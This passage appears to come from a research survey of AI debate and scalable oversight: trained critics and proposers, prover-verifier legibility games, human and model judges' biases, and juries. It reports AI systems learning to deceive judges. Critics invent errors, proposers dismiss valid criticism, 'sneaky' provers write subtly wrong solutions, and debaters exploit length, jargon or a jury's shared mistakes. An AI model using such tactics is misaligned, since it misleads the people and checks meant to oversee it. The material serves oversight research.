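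In the debates with the weakened judge, giving Alice, the proposer, the last word improved the verdicts but also taught her to make aggressive rebuttals. If she became good enough at dismissing valid criticism, the judge would start accepting wrong answers, which does more damage in training than rejecting right ones.

Another option is to let the critic agree without losing, as Elasky and colleagues did. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, but their results were no better than without a critic.

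### Truer answers with less honest arguments

In both experiments, answers could become more accurate while the critic became less honest, because training compares a proposer's attempts with each other. Wells and colleagues had the proposer make eight attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt by how far it beat the average. Suppose harsh critiques cut the share of right answers the judge accepts from 90% to 10%, and the share of wrong answers from 30% to 2%. Right answers would still be accepted more often than average, so training would favour them.

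But the proposer learns more slowly. If four of its eight attempts are right, the judge will now reject all eight about 61% of the time, in which case the proposer learns nothing from that problem. With the original acceptance rates, the judge would have accepted all eight or rejected all eight less than 1% of the time. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, learning would stop.

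A developer who wants only answers might accept a dishonest critic, since the finished system can answer without a debate. This makes sense for mathematics, where the final answer is separate from the argument for it. In a policy report or a safety assessment, the argument is much of what the reader needs. Even in mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and both teams measured only whether the final answer was right. A dishonest critic would also be little help to someone who later wanted to check the system's work.

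The dishonesty could also spread, because the same network plays both roles. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one of their settings often appeared in others. But Alice's accuracy rose even while Bob was inventing errors, so the network can learn to bluff in one role and solve problems correctly in the other. It is still unknown whether it would keep these behaviors separate on an unfamiliar task without being told which role it is playing. Training the proposer and critic as separate networks would remove this risk but double the memory needed.

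## Whether a model of the judge helps an AI system explain the truth

In these training experiments, much of what the systems learned about their judge was how to exploit its mistakes. The hopeful argument depends on systems using the same skill to explain the truth. A critic that has found a real error still has to choose what to say about it, how much to assume the judge knows and what to put first. If it chooses badly, the judge may give the same verdict as if the critic had found nothing.

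### Legibility to a particular judge

Legibility is how easily a given judge can check a piece of reasoning, so the same text can be legible to one judge and not to another. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it for an AI system that writes solutions (the prover) and a weaker one that judges them (the verifier). The prover is legible to the verifier if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that an equally capable prover could write to fool it. Without the second condition, any prover would be legible to a verifier that accepts every solution.

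Suppose Alice claims that multiplying all the primes up to some point and adding one always gives another prime. Her proof is that dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it and it must be prime. The first five results (3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311) are prime. But her last step is wrong, because the result can have a prime factor larger than any of the primes she multiplied. Bob knows this and has to explain it.

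| Judge | What Bob could say | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician | The proof rules out only the primes that Alice multiplied | The whole objection |
| Someone who knows what a prime is and has a calculator | The primes up to 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509 | That the claim is false, but not which step fails |
| Someone who can't do arithmetic | Finding no key in the first six drawers doesn't mean there is no key in the desk | That this kind of argument can fail, but not that Alice's does |

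Bob simplifies his argument for the judge with a calculator. He leaves out where the proof goes wrong, but what he says is true and the judge can confirm it. He could instead tell this judge that multiplying primes and adding one never gives a prime. The judge might then correctly reject Alice's claim, but for a false reason, since 2 × 3 + 1 is 7, which is prime.

Bob can't use the same simplification to attack a true claim, such as that 2,311 is prime, because no two smaller numbers multiply to 2,311 and a calculator check would show that he was wrong. The false rule, however, would work as well as before. True statements can also mislead the judge. Alice can correctly point out that the first five results are all prime, which makes her false claim more convincing.

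### Predicting where an explanation will help

A system that can model the judge can also decide which points need explaining. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this with a larger language model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. The student answered multi-step reasoning questions, and the teacher could explain only a fixed share of them. Its explanations gave background facts or a first step but not the answer.

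The teacher first saw a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. For each new question, it then predicted the student's confidence in the right answer without an explanation (c_pre) and with one (c_post), and explained the questions with the highest expected utility:

U = c_post − c_pre

Suppose an explanation would raise the student's confidence from 20% to 25% on a chemistry question, and from 40% to 80% on a history question. The teacher should explain the history question, even though the student is weaker at the chemistry question.

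Explaining the top fifth of the questions raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions and fell to 63% when it explained all of them, because some of its explanations were wrong. When the student reported its real confidence instead of the teacher predicting it, accuracy peaked at 81%, so a better model of the student would have helped more.

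These gains depended on the teacher having the right answers. When it had to treat its own answers as correct, explaining the top fifth gained at most 2 points, or 5 with a much stronger teacher. Tailoring the explanations to the student helped less than predicting where the student would go wrong, adding only about 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Saha and colleagues also had the teacher use the same predictions in reverse, starting with the questions where it expected its explanations to help least or do harm. By the time it had explained 60% of the questions, the student did no better than chance. The study used small models from 2023, but o3 also used information about its target well in MindGames.

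### Training the judge as well

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, let the judge improve along with the system it judged. They used school maths problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then rewarded a larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on these solutions too, so the sneaky role needed more and more training to find a way to fool it.

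The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people became slower and less accurate at checking them. When the model was trained with the verifier, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could check the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

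The model trained with the verifier was more legible but less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

The model learned to convince a small verifier in two roles, writing helpful solutions and writing sneaky ones, and in both roles what it learned also worked on people. As the helpful solutions became easier to check, the sneaky ones became harder to catch, with subtler mistakes such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. The evidence that people struggled to catch sneaky solutions is weaker, because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

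Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were equally large, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. If so, a judge that is very similar to the prover is easier to explain things to but also easier to deceive.

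Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a translator to rewrite its solution for a verifier without changing the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed (56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone). Their version of the original method, in which one model did both jobs, reached only 22.3%.

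A translator that must keep the solver's answer might learn to make wrong answers convincing. To discourage this, Kim and Lee lower its reward when it makes a wrong answer more convincing than its average attempt, but this requires the answer key. The solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test the translations on people. They also note that their single model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor result.

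Telling an AI system to be legible is no substitute for training it to be. Kenton and colleagues told the AI system, Alice, that the judge might be less capable than it was and that its reasoning had to be easy to follow. When trained without a critic, Alice still learned to skip steps and impersonate the judge.

### Knowing the verdict and bringing the judge to it

Kenton and colleagues also tested how well a critic learns to explain when it has no incentive to mislead. They trained only Bob, using the answer key. In one version, Bob acted as the judge and was rewarded for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, which he learned to do reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, he was rewarded when the usual LLM judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. His reward rose only slowly in this second version.

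The two rewards aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. But Bob could evidently learn to recognise correct solutions, so a lack of mathematical ability probably didn't cause his slow progress with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give Bob clear feedback, or too hard to persuade.

Noise in the verdicts slows learning even if the judge listens. Suppose the chance of a correct verdict is 60% after an ordinary critique and 70% after a good one. If each critique gets one verdict, Bob needs about 180 critiques of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. Averaging eight independent votes on each critique would reduce this to about 23 of each kind.

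Averaging wouldn't help with a stubborn judge. If the judge votes the same way whatever Bob writes, all of his critiques earn the same reward and he learns nothing from that problem. Researchers could tell a noisy judge from a stubborn one by asking the judge about the same solution many times, with and without a critique. A noisy judge's vote would change between attempts, while a stubborn judge would keep the same vote even after reading the critique. Kenton and colleagues leave this for future work.

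Long critiques had easily swayed the judge in the early debate runs, so it may have resisted only the arguments it couldn't follow. If so, a better model of what it could follow would have helped Bob.

The rules also made Bob's task harder than pointing out a mistake, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In the example with primes, Bob can prove Alice's claim false by giving the factors of 30,031, but not merely by showing that her proof fails.

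Even when Bob led the judge to the right verdict, he may not have explained why it was right. His reward depended only on the verdict, so he would have received the same reward for persuading the judge with a false reason as with a true one. The researchers didn't examine his arguments in detail.

### Judges who check and judges who follow

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic's knowledge helps a judge when neither has been trained. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. The baseline was open consultancy.

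They measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1. For a class of answers, such as the right ones,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the answers the judge puts in that class that belong there, and R is the share of the answers belonging there that the judge puts in it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for right answers and F1 for wrong ones. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

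The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points out of 100. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution itself, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
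| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although a simpler prompt halved the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points. In these three pairs, the critic was a better classifier than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Since the same two pairs lacked both conditions, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

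A month later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. They also found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers think the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without verifying the solution themselves, as they had been instructed to do.

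This weakens the earlier explanation that judges benefited by checking. A judge can work through a solution step by step and still accept whichever verdict the critic favoured. Debate would then improve the verdicts only because the critic was usually right and, in this set-up, could agree with the proposer. A critic trained to win would not have the same incentive to be right.

The maths results also show that more explanation can make a judge's verdicts worse. When Qwen3.5-35B judged maths solutions, its macro-F1 was 0.64 after reading only the solution, 0.54 when the proposer also defended the solution at length (consultancy), and 0.69 after a full debate. About two-thirds of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the proposer's defence lowering the consultancy score. On programming problems, a defence by the same proposer slightly improved the verdicts.

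In the comments, a researcher objected that debate might score higher on macro-F1 simply because judges accept a more even share of answers in debates. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairs that gained in the original study.

### Critiques for human reviewers

People who review AI systems' work can also follow a critic too readily, or dismiss a good one. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help started from its draft critique and could edit it. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

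The contractors wrote more complete critiques with CriticGPT than without it. Their critiques with CriticGPT contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. They weren't more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques, so the contractors' main contribution was to remove bad comments.

CriticGPT also helped people notice problems that an earlier reviewer had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem warranted a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT picked out the more suspicious answers. The researchers didn't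 train a model on the improved ratings, so the study doesn't show whether CriticGPT's help would have produced better answers.

### Evidence, explanations and over-reliance

Later work looked more closely at what to show the reviewer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this by having people check sentences written by Gemini. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checking assistant's report.

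The study focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. The assistant was right about roughly 60% of them, and people working alone did better. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
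| All of this, plus the assistant's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results and quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. The reasoning and verdicts helped most when the assistant was right, but they led raters to follow it when it was wrong. With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, help that raises accuracy by 15 points when the assistant is right reduces overall accuracy if it lowers accuracy by more than about 23 points when the assistant is wrong. Showing opposing reports prevented this over-reliance, but perhaps only because raters ignored both.

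One method used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen its quotations. This was 91.3% accurate on the full set of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The assistant therefore helped most when it gave a verdict on easy cases and showed people quotations without a verdict on hard ones.

Other studies disagree about how much harm explanations do. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who read a language model's explanation relied more on the AI system's answers and caught fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and its explanation, and could click to open two passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't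 increase over-reliance in that experiment. About 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations may therefore do less harm when people can easily check them and do so.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two other kinds of help on questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. This suggests that people were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, not catching its mistakes.

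The other method split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on questions that needed a web search, but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts were about a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI system in it was being deceptive, so the answers did not bear on what the judge had to decide.

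The best kind of help also changes as people learn. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with raters who had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer measurably affected accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full report with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate. The assistant showed the same material to everyone in a group. An assistant with a good model of each rater could have given the evidence to beginners and let experienced raters work without help.

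## Which errors human judges make, and which ones debate corrects

A debater with an accurate model of a human judge could look for mistakes that the judge makes predictably and that an opponent would struggle to correct. Experiments with people have found several possible examples, including tendencies to favor long arguments and to grow more confident in an AI system's wrong answer after trying to check it. The experiments also suggest that debate improves on a single adviser mainly by misleading fewer of the judges who start out right.

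### Techniques that exploit known biases

The most direct test is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They rewrote the true and false sides equally often, so if a technique had no effect, judges would have chosen the rewritten side about half the time.

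Judges chose it about 59% of the time, an estimated shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect (11.1 points), followed by anchoring (9.2), jargon (7.2) and fallacies (7.1). None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The longer arguments gave an additional reason with its own facts, so a judge who gave them more weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Jargon and fallacies added no evidence, so they are cleaner tests of bias, and their estimated effects were the smallest.

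The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models before any person saw it. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6-point gain was therefore measured on arguments that had already worked on an LLM judge, and a debater who simply used jargon or wrote at length would probably gain less. A trained debater might gain more, because training also keeps whatever has worked on a judge and selects much more strongly than this screen did.

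The researchers also rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent had no chance to tell the judge that the jargon added nothing or that the rewritten side had misrepresented an argument. The experiment measures how easily these techniques sway a judge, but not how much of the effect an alert opponent could undo.

The techniques raised the log-odds that the judge would choose the side using them by about 0.37, less than half of the 0.8 in the earlier hypothetical example. If the effect were the same for a judge who is normally right 75% of the time, the judge's accuracy would fall to about 68% when only the wrong side used one of these techniques. The effects would cancel if both sides used them equally well. The judges in this experiment were right only about 52% of the time even in the original debates, and judges that uncertain are easy to persuade.

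### What judges noticed

About 55% of judges reported some bias in the rewritten debates, but so did 49% in the untouched ones. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the technique may have protected them, or they may have called the side biased because they had just rejected it, since they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict. They were also no more accurate about the culprit than the other judges, and familiarity with the technique made no difference.

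The evidence judges focused on mattered more, at least in one story. A necklace disappears at a party, and the thief's pointed heels have left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 85% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others, many of whom based their verdicts on the pockets. A debater that could predict this would talk about the pockets whenever it had to accuse the colonel. In an easier story about a missing quarterback, though, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

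Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one order, with that debater going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder.

### Mistakes that debate corrected

The detective experiment recorded only final verdicts, so it can't show whether a debate improved anyone's judgement. Carro and colleagues measured this in their 2026 experiments, which involved a total of 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

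Each judge first chose between two specific statements. One pair was about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and gave up. The judge then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy argued a fixed side and didn't know what the judge believed.

The 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate about it improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The 80 who questioned a single consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group had started lower, and with groups this small, chance could explain the nine-point difference between the final figures, so the evidence that debate helped is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

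A separate group read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the judges who answered the debated question, but not significantly more often than chance. If the effect is real, debate changed people's wider understanding as well as their answer to one question.

### People with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a smaller gain on a subject people felt strongly about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4%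 to 60.0% with consultancy.

The paper's summary reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are debate's lead over consultancy, and the lead for sceptics wasn't statistically significant. Both groups' accuracy rose by about 7 points from before to after debate. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges about 7 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

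Sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as mainstream judges (62% and 64%), so people's general views about COVID-19 had little bearing on whether they got these particular claims right. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment who began with a false general belief provide a better test. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate, and with only 45 people the change wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

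### Why the gains differ

Most of the difference between the overall gains of 16 points and 7 points comes from the judges' different baselines. The following rates can be calculated from the two studies' published figures.

| Experiment | Mistaken judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
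| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

Before the debate, 59% of the judges in the science experiment were wrong, compared with 37% in the COVID-19 experiment, so more of the science judges could be corrected and fewer could be misled. If the science judges had started out as accurate as the COVID-19 judges, their switching rates would have raised their accuracy by about 6 points instead of 16.

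In both studies, debate did better than consultancy because it misled fewer of the judges who had been right. It did not correct a larger share of the mistaken ones. When a consultant in the COVID-19 experiment argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. In a debate, one debater always defends the answer the judge already holds. This matters in training, where a system would otherwise earn rewards by talking judges out of correct beliefs. Debate helps less when the judge starts out with the wrong answer, because one debater then defends the mistake.

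The 8.6-point shift in the detective experiment measures how far verdicts move when only one debater uses a technique. It isn't a third estimate of what the other two experiments measured, because in those both debaters were copies of one model with similar instructions. If only the debater arguing for the false answer had such an advantage, it could cancel roughly half of a 16-point gain.

### Growing confidence in wrong answers

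The consultants in these experiments defended a wrong answer about half the time, so judges gained nothing by trusting them. In real use, judges often know that an AI system is usually right, so they have a good reason to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

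For each question, participants gave their initial confidence, read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave their confidence again. They knew that the answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without help from other AI systems, and gave a final judgement. On average, the research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

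Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI system, which justifies some extra confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is 75% confident in an answer, and that a search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. A judge who finds nothing should become about 81% confident. But average confidence across all wrong answers, including those the search exposes, should fall to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people searched for support, gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or both. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones on which ordinary searches mislead people.

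Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Experts later reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Debate could help here because an opponent can point out the contradiction the judge failed to find. A preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested only a minimal version of this, in which the arguments didn't respond to each other. People who talked to GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. This is little evidence about full debates, but it does show that judges can struggle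 to do better than they would by always trusting the system.

People who simply trust the system catch none of its mistakes, so they aren't overseeing it. Recchia and colleagues found signs of such trust when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot less were right more often. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

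### Do LLM judges make the same mistakes?

Most debate training has used LLM judges, so it matters how closely their weaknesses match people's. Carro and colleagues showed the same science debates to people and to several language models, and the results varied widely.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
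| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had already learned most of the facts, so debate gave them little new information. The small models tended to pick the side whose argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so a debater that learned to exploit this tendency in Gemma would gain nothing from it with Claude.

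To imitate people with mistaken views, the researchers also instructed language models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with such a belief fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while people with false beliefs became more accurate. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. Claude may have been following the first instruction, so this isn't good evidence that it is more stubborn than people.

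In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 58% of debates if their mistakes had been unrelated. They evidently shared some errors, but far from all.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each human judge, including age, politics and views on COVID-19. In consultancy, this raised its agreement with that person from 52% to 65%. In debate, agreement stayed about the same, at 66%. Personal background may affect the verdict less when a judge sees both sides, which would make a profile less useful to a debater than to a consultant. LLM judges playing the people described were also about as accurate when the debaters knew the profiles (78.5%) as when they didn't (77.3%).

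### Whether persuasive tactics would carry over

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 language models rate 631 opening speeches on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual human raters as closely as those raters agreed with one another.

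The scores themselves differed more. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human raters both gave speeches by human experts an average score of about 4. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, an average of about 1.5, nearly two points below the human raters' average. This difference matters less in debate, where the judge compares two sides, than in consultancy, where a single score may become the reward.

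The similar rankings from human and LLM judges suggest that training a debater to please an LLM judge would also make it somewhat more persuasive to people. But the topics were policy questions with no correct answer, so the result can't show whether people and models are fooled by the same false claims. The speeches also weren't written to exploit any particular judge. Training would find the rare speeches that fool one judge, and two judges who agree about ordinary speeches can still disagree about those.

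The detective experiment comes closer to testing this, because the researchers selected arguments that had swayed language models and then showed them to people. The paper doesn't compare the two groups, but it lists the models' verdicts. The six models chose the rewritten side 75% of the time, and people chose it 59% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the rewriting had no effect, so the shift in people was about a third as large as the shift in the models. The true fraction may be larger, because the researchers chose the debates using those same model verdicts, which inflates the models' figure.

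General techniques such as writing more or sounding expert will therefore probably work on people too, but less well. Tricks that depend on a quirk of one model, such as Gemma's preference for the first argument, are less likely to work on people. Arnesen and colleagues' trained consultants fit this pattern, because their tactics apparently suited the original judge specifically.

### Juries

Putting a question to several judges and taking a vote, like asking one person the same question repeatedly, removes independent mistakes but not shared ones, and people tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single judge is then right 74% of the time overall, and a jury of seven 87% of the time, but the jury is right only 3% of the time on the hard questions. Adding more judges could not raise overall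 accuracy above 90%, and a debater that could steer every dispute towards the hard questions would mislead the jury more often than it would a single judge.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a more diverse jury might share fewer mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, first forming 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges in the study.

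Voting improved accuracy by about as much as would be expected from independent judges, since three who are each right 57.6% of the time would reach a correct majority 61% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final score by only two groups out of 72. When most members of a group started with the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

Discussion helped people less than voting did. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%. The discussion left it at 62% but made them more confident. When one person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a gain that could be due to chance.

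Juries of language models gained less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither ordinary nor weighted voting produced a significant improvement, and seven copies did no better. Requiring the copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because judges with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven drawn from five different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the profiles. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked better than discussion for people.

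Confidence weighting may also be easy to exploit. In the science debates, 61% of people's verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the rewritten side. If votes were weighted by confidence, a debater that learned to make its supporters feel certain would increase the weight of their votes without persuading any more judges.

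### Debaters that learn to persuade a jury

None of the debaters in these jury experiments were trained against the jury. If the same judges sat on every panel, debaters could learn the panel's mistakes through training, just as they learn a single judge's. A debater facing a fixed jury of three also needs to persuade only two of them, so it could ignore the most careful judge.

Drawing a new jury for each debate from a large pool protects against weaknesses that few judges share, but makes weaknesses that most judges share easier to exploit. Suppose a trick always works on one judge in five and never on the rest. It fools a single random judge 20% of the time, but a majority of three only about 10% of the time. If the trick works on three judges in five, it fools a single judge 60% of the time and a majority of three about 65% of the time. The protection also depends on how votes are converted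 into a reward. If the debater earns a third of the reward for each vote, the first trick still earns 20% of the maximum on average, the same as with a single judge, so voting doesn't reduce the incentive to use it.

Mixed juries of people and language models could help if the two groups have different weaknesses, and their verdicts on debates partly suggest that they do. But in the detective experiment some arguments swayed both groups, and training a debater against a mixed jury would reward it for finding more of them.

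The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has included human judgement in its research priorities for alignment, with questions such as how to deal with systematic human error. Carro and colleagues cite it among those who have suggested using several judges in debate. Nobody has yet run the experiment needed to answer these questions, which would train debaters against one jury and then check their accuracy and tactics with judges who had no part in the training.
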